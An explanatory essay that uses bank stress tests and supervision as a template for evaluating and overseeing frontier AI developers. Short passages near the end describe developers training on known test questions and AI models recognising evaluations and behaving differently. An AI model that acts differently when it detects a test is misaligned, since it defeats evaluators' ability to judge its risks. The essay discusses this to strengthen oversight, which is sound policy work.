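# Bank stress tests and macroprudential supervision as a model for evaluating frontier AI

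## What a bank stress test is and what the first ones achieved

A bank stress test estimates how well a bank's capital, the money that absorbs its losses, would hold up in a specified hypothetical crisis. US officials ran the first big public test in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Authorities in the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and elsewhere have since adopted the practice, and a bank that does badly usually has to hold more capital or pay less to its shareholders. Several writers, and more recently AI companies, have proposed similar oversight for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

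AI developers already know a different kind of test, the AI evaluation, which examines what a model can do or tends to do so that people can judge its risks. An evaluator might give the model a simulated company network and see whether it can break in, or give it an opportunity to deceive a user and count how often it does. The result is a score or a description of behaviour, and there is no agreed formula for converting it into an amount of expected harm.

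### Capital and supervision

A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called capital. When borrowers default, the loss comes out of capital first, so depositors and other lenders lose nothing until the capital is gone. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), capital reassures depositors, creditors and the bank itself that a surprise loss will not stop it from lending.

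The capital ratio is this loss-absorbing equity divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets. For example, a hypothetical bank has $20 billion in government bonds, which count at zero, $40 billion in mortgages, which count at half, and $40 billion in business loans, which count in full. Its risk-weighted assets are $60 billion, so with $6 billion of equity its capital ratio is 10%. The weakness of these weights is that they are based on past experience. In *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, Tarullo (2024) gives the example of a mortgage weight based on historical losses, which will be too low if house prices fall across the whole country at once. Tarullo oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2009 to 2017.

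Supervision means continuing oversight of a firm by officials who have access to its information and discretion to act. Microprudential supervision targets the safety of one firm, and macroprudential supervision targets risks that build up across firms together. These goals can conflict. A bank that is short of capital can sensibly raise its capital ratio by lending less, but if all the large banks do so in the same recession, businesses cannot borrow and the recession gets worse. Tarullo explains that the designers of the 2009 test therefore held each bank's balance sheet at its starting size, so that no bank could reach the target on paper by shrinking.

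### The steps of a test

Officials begin with a scenario, an imagined crisis described by the paths of unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables over two or three years. The bank then gives them data on what it owns. For mortgages, this includes the type of loan, its size relative to the value of the house, the borrower's credit score and the year the loan was made.

Analysts use models to combine the scenario with the data. A loss model estimates what share of mortgages with given features will default if unemployment and house prices follow the scenario, and how much the bank will lose on them. Other models project the income the bank would still earn. Losses that exceed income and reserves reduce capital, and the analysts track the capital ratio through the scenario to find its lowest point. If that point is too low, the bank must usually build up capital by forgoing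 dividends and share buybacks, according to the law professor Kathryn Judge in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*.

### The test of 2009

By late 2008 investors could not tell which large US banks were sound. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that the banks themselves often had no credible answer to questions about their mortgage exposures, so investors assumed the worst. Barr was then at the Treasury and later became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision.

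On February 10, 2009, the government announced what became the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). It covered the 19 US bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and over half of its loans. In the "more adverse" scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and stayed flat in 2010, house prices fell another 22%, and unemployment rose to 8.9% (summarised in Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*).

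More than 150 examiners and analysts from three agencies worked on the 2009 US stress test for ten weeks. Bernanke (2009) describes the process in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as Federal Reserve chairman four days after the results came out. Each bank first estimated its own losses and earnings. The agencies gave banks indicative ranges, such as two-year losses of 3 to 4% on prime mortgages, 21 to 28% on subprime mortgages and 18 to 20% on credit cards, but a bank could depart from them if it had evidence. Examiners then checked the submissions for over-optimistic assumptions and missing information, and adjusted them using their own judgment and the other banks' figures. Finally, they ran their own statistical models on loan data that every bank had supplied in the same format. Examiners can do little of this when they see one bank at a time, whereas comparing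 figures from 19 banks makes an implausibly low loss rate easy to spot.

The results came out on May 7. In the adverse scenario, the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over two years. Their loss rate on loans would be 9.1%, higher than in any two-year period since 1920, including the Great Depression. To absorb the losses, the banks had the capital they already held and about $363 billion of expected revenue, after additions to reserves. The Federal Reserve set target ratios for the end of 2010 of 6% for Tier 1 capital, which included some preferred stock, and 4% for common equity alone. Nearly every bank would meet the Tier 1 target, but ten would miss the common equity target, by a total of $185 billion as of the end of 2008. Asset sales, restructured securities and better earnings had since covered $110 billion of that, leaving $75 billion. Bank of America had the largest remaining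 gap, $33.9 billion. The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out.

Nine of the ten firms that needed more capital raised it without new public money. In November the Federal Reserve (2009) counted $39 billion of newly issued shares and similar securities, $23 billion of preferred stock converted into common equity, and $9 billion from sales of businesses and assets. The conversions brought in no new money but improved the banks' capacity to absorb losses. The tenth firm, the car lender GMAC, could not raise enough and turned to a government programme for the motor industry.

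Some academics and market participants thought the test was not severe enough, and unemployment did exceed the scenario, averaging 9.3% in 2009. To check the loss projections, GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report from the audit office of Congress, halved the test's two-year estimates and compared them with the banks' actual losses in 2009. Overall losses were generally lower than the halved estimates. First mortgages lost 1.9%, against an estimate of 3.5 to 4.25%, while credit cards lost 10.1%, slightly more than estimated. Halving is a crude method because losses rarely spread evenly over two years, and government support for the economy reduced actual losses.

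### What the backstop did

A backstop is public money or a public guarantee available to a firm that the test finds too weak. SCAP's backstop was the Treasury's promise to put capital into any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately, supported by the $700 billion Congress had given the Treasury in 2008. Judge argues that this backstop is why regulators were willing to run a rigorous test. Officials who announce that a bank is billions of dollars short, but cannot provide the money, may set off a run, so their safest course is a mild or confidential test. Barr also gives the backstop a big role in SCAP's success, and adds that rigour and openness mattered even more because public funds were at stake.

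The Treasury invested nothing under the programme it had created for the purpose, and closed it in November 2009. According to Tarullo, the terms were relatively unattractive, so banks preferred to raise capital in the market once it reopened to them. But public money had also helped to recapitalise the banks, since taxpayers already held stakes in 18 of the 19 firms from earlier rounds of the rescue.

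Share prices give some evidence of which part of the programme mattered to investors. In an event study, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with the financial sector, then measured how far returns departed from that pattern around four dates. Neither the announcement in February nor the publication of the method in April had a clear effect. The big movement came on February 23 to 25, when the Treasury published the terms of its capital offer and Bernanke told Congress that the test would not serve as a basis for nationalising banks. Over those three days, the banks later found to need capital beat their predicted return by about 25 percentage points on average, or 17 when weighted by size. Shares in the other banks barely moved. The cost of insuring against default by the weaker banks also fell, which Peristiani and colleagues read as relief among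 bondholders that the banks would not be nationalised.

So investors had largely worked out by February which banks were weak, but not how weak they were. When the results arrived in May, shares rose again at nine of the ten banks found short of capital, by 10 to 13 percentage points more than predicted. The tenth, GMAC, had no listed shares. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) describes the rise as puzzling at first, because a finding of too little capital ought to be bad news. But analysts had expected a total shortfall of $100 to $200 billion, and the figure was $75 billion. Once the researchers allowed for the shortfall that investors seemed to expect at each bank, a larger announced shortfall went with a lower return.

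That is decent evidence that the test produced information the market lacked. It rests on 18 banks and on an indirect measure of expectations, each bank's share price reaction in February. It also cannot show that the information ended the panic, because the guarantees, the capital and the reassurance about nationalisation arrived in the same months. The 2010 working paper concluded that the test had helped quell the panic. The abstract of the journal version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), claims only that the results fit the view that the tests produced valuable information.

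More generally, event studies can miss the information in a stress test, as Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) explain in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. If the results are good news for half of the banks and bad news for the rest, the average return is zero and the test looks uninformative. Investors also know the publication date in advance, so prices already reflect their guesses. Flannery and colleagues therefore measured trading volume and the size of price movements regardless of direction, and found that disclosures through 2015 did carry news, more of it about riskier banks. Share prices could be reacting only to what the results imply for dividends, so Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), in *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, compared several kinds of asset. They found that investors also valued the signal about resilience.

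### From emergency measure to annual requirement

The Federal Reserve had described SCAP as a one-off, but its success led Congress to require yearly stress tests of large banks in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act stress test (DFAST) projects each bank's losses, income and capital ratios under a common scenario. In a linked exercise, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), which began in 2011, each bank submitted a plan for its dividends and buybacks. The Federal Reserve could object if the plan would take the bank below the minimum capital ratios in the scenario.

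In 2009 officials could extend the recession already under way, but for later tests, run outside a crisis, they had to invent one. They decided that unemployment in the scenario must always peak at 10% or more, so that the test would stay severe in good years. The Federal Reserve also stopped building on the banks' own estimates and ran its own models. It kept the details of those models from the banks, and the industry later fought this secrecy in court. It also began to judge how well each bank managed risk, and until 2019 it could block a bank's payouts on those grounds alone. During SCAP, Tarullo writes, supervisors had been startled to find that many of the largest banks needed days to add up what a single important trading partner owed them.

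The annual tests had no public backstop like the $700 billion. Some Federal Reserve staff warned that, without one, publishing each bank's results might scare depositors and investors away from any bank that fell short. No such runs followed, though the shares of banks that failed the test sometimes dropped. In a calm year, a bank could make up a shortfall by keeping profits it had planned to pay out. The need for a public backstop therefore depends on how quickly a firm must fix the problem and whether it can do so with its own resources.

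Common equity ratios at the tested banks rose from 4.9% in early 2009 to 12.3% at the end of 2018. The tests contributed, but regulators also raised the ordinary capital minimums in that period, and Tarullo points out that higher fixed requirements could have lifted capital just as far. In his view, the particular merit of a test is that it puts the extra capital where the risk is.

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve merged the test with its ordinary capital rules in the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020). Under this rule the test result sets a stress capital buffer, the extra capital that a large US bank must hold:

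*buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the scenario) + one year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%*

Dividends are expressed as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The bank's full requirement is a minimum of 4.5%, plus the buffer, plus a surcharge if it is a very large bank whose failure would damage the whole system.

Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12.0% and falls to 9.5% in the test. The 2.5-point fall plus planned dividends worth 0.6% gives a buffer of 3.1%. Adding the 4.5% minimum and a 1.5% surcharge brings the requirement to 9.1%, so the bank has 2.9 points to spare. If its ratio drops below 9.1%, it faces limits on dividends and buybacks, which tighten as the ratio falls further. If the ratio had fallen only 1.5 points in the test, the fall plus dividends would be 2.1%, so the 2.5% floor would apply and the requirement would be 8.5%.

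The same bank would have passed the old review if two years of planned dividends and buybacks did not use up the 5 percentage points between 9.5% and 4.5%. The new rule ended this pass-or-fail review. From October 2020 the buffer applied every day, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *Federal Reserve Finalizes “Stress Capital Buffer”*. The rule was also more lenient in one respect, since banks no longer had to show that they could afford buybacks or a second year of dividends. The Federal Reserve (2020) presented the change as a simplification that preserved strong requirements. Brainard (2020), an early supporter of the idea who voted against the final version, said in *Statement by Governor Brainard* that it would cut required common equity by $60 billion, or 5%. Barr instead regrets that a formula leaves supervisors less room to consider a bank's particular circumstances.

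### Europe's false start

European regulators copied the public test quickly, and their first two attempts went badly. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which coordinated national authorities, published results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but by the end of November Ireland had agreed to an €85 billion international rescue, largely because of its banks. The committee's successor, the European Banking Authority, tested 90 banks in 2011 and failed eight. The Franco-Belgian lender Dexia passed comfortably in July, but the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it in October.

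Neither scenario included a default by a euro-area government, the event investors feared most. The tests also largely accepted the banks' own valuations of their loans, which in Ireland were far too high. Dexia's problem was instead that it had funded long-term assets with short-term loans, which lenders stopped renewing. A test of capital hardly measures that danger. SCAP did not cover it either, as Bernanke acknowledged in 2009, but by then the US government was already guaranteeing bank debt.

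The European Central Bank took a different approach in 2014, shortly before taking over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. It began with an asset quality review, in which inspection teams spent months going through loan files at 130 banks to check the recorded values, and cut them by about €48 billion. The banks ran their stress test projections during the review, and supervisors then incorporated its corrections into the results. The combined exercise found 25 banks short of capital by a total of €25 billion, and 12 of them had covered their shortfalls by the time the results were published in October. Investors took this exercise more seriously than the earlier ones, but the review was not the only reason, because markets were also much calmer in 2014.

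### The case for copying the model

This reconstruction of the argument for treating frontier AI developers the same way has four premises and does not use any one advocate's wording.

1. *The test captures the danger that matters.* SCAP centred on housing losses, the thing investors were afraid of. The European tests of 2010 and 2011 missed government default and the loss of funding.
2. *The firm cannot tailor itself to the test.* In 2009 the banks had no chance to, because the test used their balance sheets from the end of 2008, weeks before anyone announced it.
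3. *The tester is independent and believed.* US examiners overruled the banks' estimates and published enough for outsiders to check the reasoning.
4. *A bad result triggers a remedy that works.* Every bank that falls short needs the same thing, more capital, and in 2009 the Treasury would supply it if nobody else did. Frontier AI has no such backstop.

If all four hold for AI, officials could find a dangerous weakness at a developer before it did harm, and have it fixed. The argument depends on having all four together. An independent examiner with an unpredictable scenario would still have passed Dexia if it looked only at capital, and even a perfectly accurate test of the Irish banks in 2010 would not have provided the money they needed.

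## Choosing scenarios and deciding what the tested firm may know

Any scenario leaves out most of the crises that could happen. Officials narrow the choice by looking for one that is "severe but plausible", the standard Barr applies to the 2009 test. Nobody learns much from a mild scenario, because every bank passes. Every bank fails an extreme one, and the capital needed to survive it could cost the economy more than the added safety is worth.

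The Federal Reserve has published its approach to choosing scenarios since 2013. It first sets the path of unemployment, then chooses consistent paths for output, prices and interest rates, following the pattern of US recessions since the Second World War. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the Federal Reserve can also add "salient risks", which are features of the current economy that look more dangerous than usual.

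Unemployment in the scenario must peak at 10% or higher, so it has to rise at least six points if it starts at 4%, but only three if it starts at 7%. Barr's reason for the rule is that borrowers look safest in a boom, so a model can badly underestimate how many will default in a downturn.

In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) announced in February, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall about 30% and commercial property prices fall 39%. The big trading banks also face a sudden market shock and the default of their largest trading partner. All 32 banks passed, meaning that their capital stayed above the minimum. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that their combined capital fell less than in any test since the 2020 reform. This could mean that the banks had become safer or that the test had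 become easier. Barr suspected that the test had become easier. He dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) because the Federal Reserve had changed its models in ways that made the test less severe.

### Other scenarios, and starting from failure

The standard stress-test scenario is a recession, when interest rates usually fall and the value of a bank's bonds rises. That makes it a poor test for a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. While Michael Barr was in charge of supervision, the Federal Reserve ran extra scenarios alongside the main one. One combined a weak economy with high inflation, and another included the failure of large non-bank trading partners. The Federal Reserve did not use these extra scenarios to set capital requirements.

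A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works back to events that could cause it. A bank might have $6 billion of equity, $60 billion of risk-weighted assets and $40 billion of mortgages. A loss of $3.3 billion, or 8.25% of the mortgages, would cut its equity to $2.7 billion, the minimum of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Its managers then look for events that could cause a loss that large, such as the closure of the main employer in a region where the bank lends heavily, and decide which are likely enough to guard against.

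UK regulators require banks to do this. The method can find a weakness that no common scenario would expose, but officials cannot easily compare the results across banks. A bank that does not want to change can also always name causes too far-fetched to act on.

### How a published test went stale

A good scenario can become a bad one if officials go too long without updating it. This happened with the US government's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgages by mid-2008.

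In 1992 Congress created a regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to tie their capital to a stress test. The law required OFHEO to make the test specific enough for anyone with the data to run it, so the agency published every equation, parameter and scenario. The rule took almost a decade to complete and came into force in 2002. Each quarter, the companies had to show that they could survive ten years of bad conditions. They passed all 24 times, with much more capital than the test required. In September 2008 the government took control of both, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

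In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. The model also ignored borrowers' credit scores. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times the forecast. The scenario was also too mild. It had house prices falling 11% from peak to trough, against 18% in reality, and rising slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are becoming more likely to default.

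The researchers then reran the test with improvements OFHEO could have made. If OFHEO had re-estimated the model every quarter and added variables such as credit scores, the test would have shown a capital shortage about a year before the takeover. With the actual fall in house prices as the scenario, it would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover. Even in the improved test, the companies passed for most of the boom, because it covered only loans they already held or guaranteed. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007.

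Frame and colleagues suspect that OFHEO never updated the model because of the disclosure rules, since any material change meant another round of public rule-making. That is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also formidable lobbyists, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, so it might have avoided an unwelcome update even with a secret model. *Transparent stress tests?*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, cites the episode as a sign that gaming is the norm. The reconstruction supports the narrower claim that a model this outdated would have missed the losses whether or not anyone set out to exploit it.

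### Macro hedges

The "macro hedges" that some US banks bought in the late 2010s are better evidence of gaming. These financial contracts would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Barr recalls that they cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks. But they gave little real protection because they were short-term, and a bank would have had to keep renewing them at ruinous prices as a recession took hold. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

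One can still reasonably argue that banks had not substantially gamed the tests. Some large banks failed them in the early years and had to scale back their payouts. A few billion dollars of hedges is also small compared with the $1 trillion of common equity that the tested banks have added since 2009, by the Federal Reserve's count. But this record comes from years when the details of the models were secret and supervisors could respond quickly to new ways of gaming the tests, so it is weak evidence about what banks would do if they knew those details.

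### The fight over secrecy

Until 2018 the Federal Reserve published only a broad description of its models. From 2019 it released some equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but held back the rest. In December 2024 it announced that it would publish the models for comment, and bank trade associations sued it that month over the secrecy.

Banks argue that the models and scenarios have the force of law because the test result sets the stress capital buffer. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, argues that administrative law and the constitutional guarantee of due process therefore entitle the public to see and comment on them. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, made a practical case for disclosure in February 2026, saying that public feedback would help correct deficiencies in the models and make the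 Federal Reserve more accountable. A bank that knows how much capital a line of business will require can also plan further ahead, which might lead it to lend more.

In October 2025, Barr set out ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He expected yearly rounds of comment to slow down changes to the models, as he believes happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He also expected banks to complain about whatever raised their requirements and keep quiet about whatever lowered them, so the test would get weaker over time. Banks would also move into assets whose risk the models underestimate. If they all relied on the official models instead of developing their own, they would share the same blind spots, which he calls "model monoculture". He also objected that the Federal Reserve cannot take back a model once it has published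 it.

Leitner and Williams (2020) examine the trade-off mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank passes if it chooses the safe asset, or if the regulator's estimate of the risky asset's value is above a threshold. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and also bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

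In one of their examples, the safe asset always pays $1. The risky asset pays $2 in normal times and ω, which is less than $1, in a crisis. The crisis has probability p and, if the bank holds the risky asset, costs society a further L. Compared with the safe asset, the risky one brings:

*gain to the bank = 2(1 − p) + pω − 1*

*gain to society = gain to the bank − pL*

Suppose p is 10% and L is $8.50. The bank gains 0.80 + 0.10ω, which is always positive. Society gains 0.10ω − 0.05, which is positive only if ω is above 0.50.

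If the regulator reveals a passing estimate, the bank buys the risky asset even when it knows that ω is 0.20 and society will lose. Keeping the estimate secret makes the bank more careful, but it can also deter investments that are good for society. Suppose ω is 0.60, so that the investment is good for society and would earn the bank $0.86 if it passed the test. If the bank thinks it has a 60% chance of passing and failure would cost it $2, its expected result is 0.6 × 0.86 − 0.4 × 2, or about −$0.28, and it does not invest. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. If the chance of passing rises to 80%, the expected result is about $0.29 and the bank invests.

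In this model, full secrecy beats full disclosure whenever the regulator can set the threshold freely. Full disclosure is better when banks differ widely and must all meet the same threshold, because a test easy enough for cautious banks lets reckless ones take too much risk. Partial disclosure can also beat full secrecy, for example when the regulator reveals only whether its estimate for an asset is high or low. Leitner and Williams leave out the benefit of disclosure that Bowman stresses, which is that outsiders might find mistakes and make the regulator's estimate more accurate.

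The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports only five comments. The final scenarios were much the same as the proposed ones and showed no sign of the weakening Barr feared, though five comments are not much of a public check. The models are a bigger worry. Barr pointed out that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. According to the proposal, changes to the revenue model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates.

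The Federal Reserve's board adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The board will now invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Under the calendar it had proposed, draft scenarios come out by October 15 and final ones by the following February 15, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

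The board will also average each bank's two latest results when it sets the buffer. It expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the averaging begins in 2028 so that both results come from models that have been through public comment. The drawback is that the buffer responds more slowly when a bank takes on more risk. If the bank's result worsens from 2.5% to 4.5%, the average rises only to 3.5% in the first year. The board froze the buffers until 2027 while it reviewed the comments.

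Barr would have preferred to stop using the stress test to set binding capital requirements and to use fixed rules instead. Banks would then lose their legal claim to see the models, but the requirements would fit each bank's particular risks less closely.

### Tests that developers and models can recognise

AI developers, like banks, are tempted to prepare for the specific test, and they can do it more directly. A bank has to buy or sell something to improve its result, but a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, or on close variants, until the score improves, whether or not the model becomes safer in use. This can also happen by accident when published test questions end up in the training data.

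Evaluators can respond by keeping questions private and replacing them often. Leitner and Williams's results suggest that a developer might then hold back a useful model for fear of failing a test it could not predict. As a compromise, evaluators could publish the dangers under test and the standard a model must meet, but keep the tasks secret. They would also need freedom to change the tasks quickly, because AI developers release new models every few months, whereas OFHEO's model took years to become dangerously outdated. An evaluation of one version does not cover the next, much as OFHEO's test did not cover the following year's loans.

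Even when the developer does not know the test scenarios, AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A bank's managers may mislead an examiner, but the examination does not change how likely a mortgage is to default. An AI evaluator therefore has to make the test look like ordinary use to the model, as well as keep it secret from the company. This presumably gets harder as models become more capable.

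The nearest AI equivalent to the pre-announcement balance sheets of 2009 would be records of what a model did in ordinary use before anyone announced a review. No developer could have trained the model for that review, although the model might still have suspected it was being tested. The records would contain few of the rare situations that worry evaluators most, so evaluators would still need to construct their own tests.

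### Scenarios without a loss history

Bank analysts can estimate the losses from a fall in house prices because lenders have decades of records on millions of loans. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI, so an evaluator cannot look up how often a dangerous ability leads to a catastrophe.

Central banks faced a milder version of this problem with climate change. In 2021 the Bank of England asked the largest UK banks and insurers to estimate their losses over 30 years under early government action, late action and no additional action. In 2023 the Federal Reserve ran a smaller pilot with the six largest US banks. It covered property damage from events such as a severe hurricane, and the effects on borrowers of a move away from fossil fuels. Neither exercise set a capital requirement. The US banks reported large gaps in their data, including on the buildings securing their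 loans and the insurance on those buildings.

Exploratory exercises are attractive for AI because officials can use scenarios too uncertain to support a binding rule. Firms have less reason to game these exercises, and officials can change the scenarios from year to year. For example, officials could ask every frontier AI developer to work through the theft of its most capable model, then compare how soon each would notice and what it could still do. Developers could also run a reverse stress test, in which they start from a catastrophe and trace which safeguards would have had to fail, without needing to know how likely the catastrophe was.

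However, the climate exercises could draw on records of past floods and storms, even if future ones will be worse, and banks could measure the damage as loan losses. AI catastrophes have no such history and no agreed unit of harm. Exploratory exercises also have no automatic consequences. Under Barr's plan for the bank tests, the Federal Reserve could still order an individual bank to hold more capital in exceptional cases. Unless a regulator had a similar power over AI developers, the developer would decide how to respond to a bad result.

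## Who runs the test and who sees the results

The case for copying bank stress tests depends on having an independent tester whose findings people believe. Bank regulators have split the testing with the banks in several ways, and they learn something different from each.

### The supervisor's models and the bank's own

In the annual US test, the Federal Reserve runs its own models on data that the banks supply. All the banks face the same assumptions, so no bank can improve its result with a more optimistic model. But a common model handles unusual businesses badly, and an error in it affects every bank. The Federal Reserve also learns little from the test about how well a bank's managers understand its risks.

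The Dodd-Frank Act also requires the largest US banks to run their own stress tests. A bank knows its borrowers and contracts better than any official does, and supervisors can see from the exercise whether it can add up its exposures. But the bank benefits from a low estimate of its losses.

In the main European test, banks project their own losses under a common scenario and method, and supervisors then challenge the figures. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) found signs of bias even after those checks. It compares the 2014 and 2016 tests and estimates how much of the change in each bank's projected losses came from the new scenario and how much from changes to the bank's models. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks that the new scenario would have hit hardest. Some of those changes may have been real improvements, but it is hard to see why improvements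 alone would produce that pattern.

AI developers mostly test themselves and sometimes let an outsider check the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports on its own systems, and the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed parts of the August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) also drew on extensive non-public data. In it, METR agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which outsiders with only the company's report would have had trouble spotting.

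### Rules for checking a model

Bank supervisors also expect a bank to check the models it uses in certain ways. The Federal Reserve and the regulator of national banks set these out in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. A bank had to develop each model soundly, with suitable data, testing and documentation. People independent of the developers then had to validate it by examining its logic, monitoring its performance and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The board and senior managers were responsible for governance, including keeping a list of all models and setting limits on their use.

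SR 11-7 called the underlying principle "effective challenge". Critics of a model need enough skill to find its faults, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. For example, a validator might find that a bank had built its mortgage model only on data from years of rising house prices, and block its use until the developers fixed it. The AI equivalent would be a team that had not built the model and could delay its release if the safety evaluations were unsound.

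In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced its bank guidance SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which leaves out generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Frontier AI developers build both. Anyone extending the bank guidance to these systems is therefore working from a superseded document and has to write the AI part from scratch. Separating builders from validators should be easy to copy, but comparing forecasts with outcomes will be much harder without a record of AI catastrophes.

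### Supervision of AI developers

Supervision gives officials continuing access to a developer rather than a test result from a single date. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

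Wills argues that because the worst risks from AI are still speculative and the technology changes quickly, a detailed rule written today may restrict harmless work and miss the real danger. Supervisors can instead build expertise first and intervene when they have a reason to. They can also learn about models that a developer uses internally and has not announced. However, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article behind the post, Wills supports supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion.

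Some advocates go further and want a permanent supervisory team dedicated to each developer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Such a team gets to know the firm's systems and staff, and it can ask for information that the firm did not expect to provide, which makes the evaluation harder to game. The team does not have to work on site. One US bank regulator posts examiners permanently at large banks, but UK regulators generally do not.

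The argument for dedicated teams in AI is that serious harm could begin between releases. A developer might use its newest model to help build the next one, and a flaw in the newest model could spread to its successor before anyone ran a pre-release test. Dedicated teams are expensive, but few would be needed because only a handful of US companies work at the frontier.

One objection is capture, where supervisors come to serve the firm's interests. They may hope for a job there or absorb the views of people they see every day. AI companies pay far more than governments, which makes their job offers more tempting and worsens the shortage of expert officials. Wills thinks agencies can compete by offering public service and real decision-making power. In banking, US law partly addresses the job offers by making senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they oversaw,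 but it doesn't stop them from absorbing the bank's views while they supervise it.

Officials with discretion may treat one firm more harshly than another for no good reason, or may see a problem and do too little about it. The second happened with Silicon Valley Bank. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had the access and the legal powers, and had spotted much of what was wrong, but did not force the bank to fix it in time. Closer access to AI developers would not solve the problem of officials failing to act on what they find.

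Wills also warns that supervisors who hold company secrets become targets for hackers. Evaluators already face this threat. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but regards both incidents as near misses.

### An industry body or government evaluators

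One idea under discussion in 2026 is an industry regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokerage firms. Member firms fund FINRA through fees, and it writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

An industry body for AI modeled on FINRA could pay salaries closer to the industry's and hire faster than a government department. Its main weakness would be having so few members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can withstand a dispute with any one of them. If five developers supplied most of an AI regulator's budget and expertise, each would have far more influence over it. The government agency overseeing the regulator would still need enough experts of its own to notice when it was too lenient.

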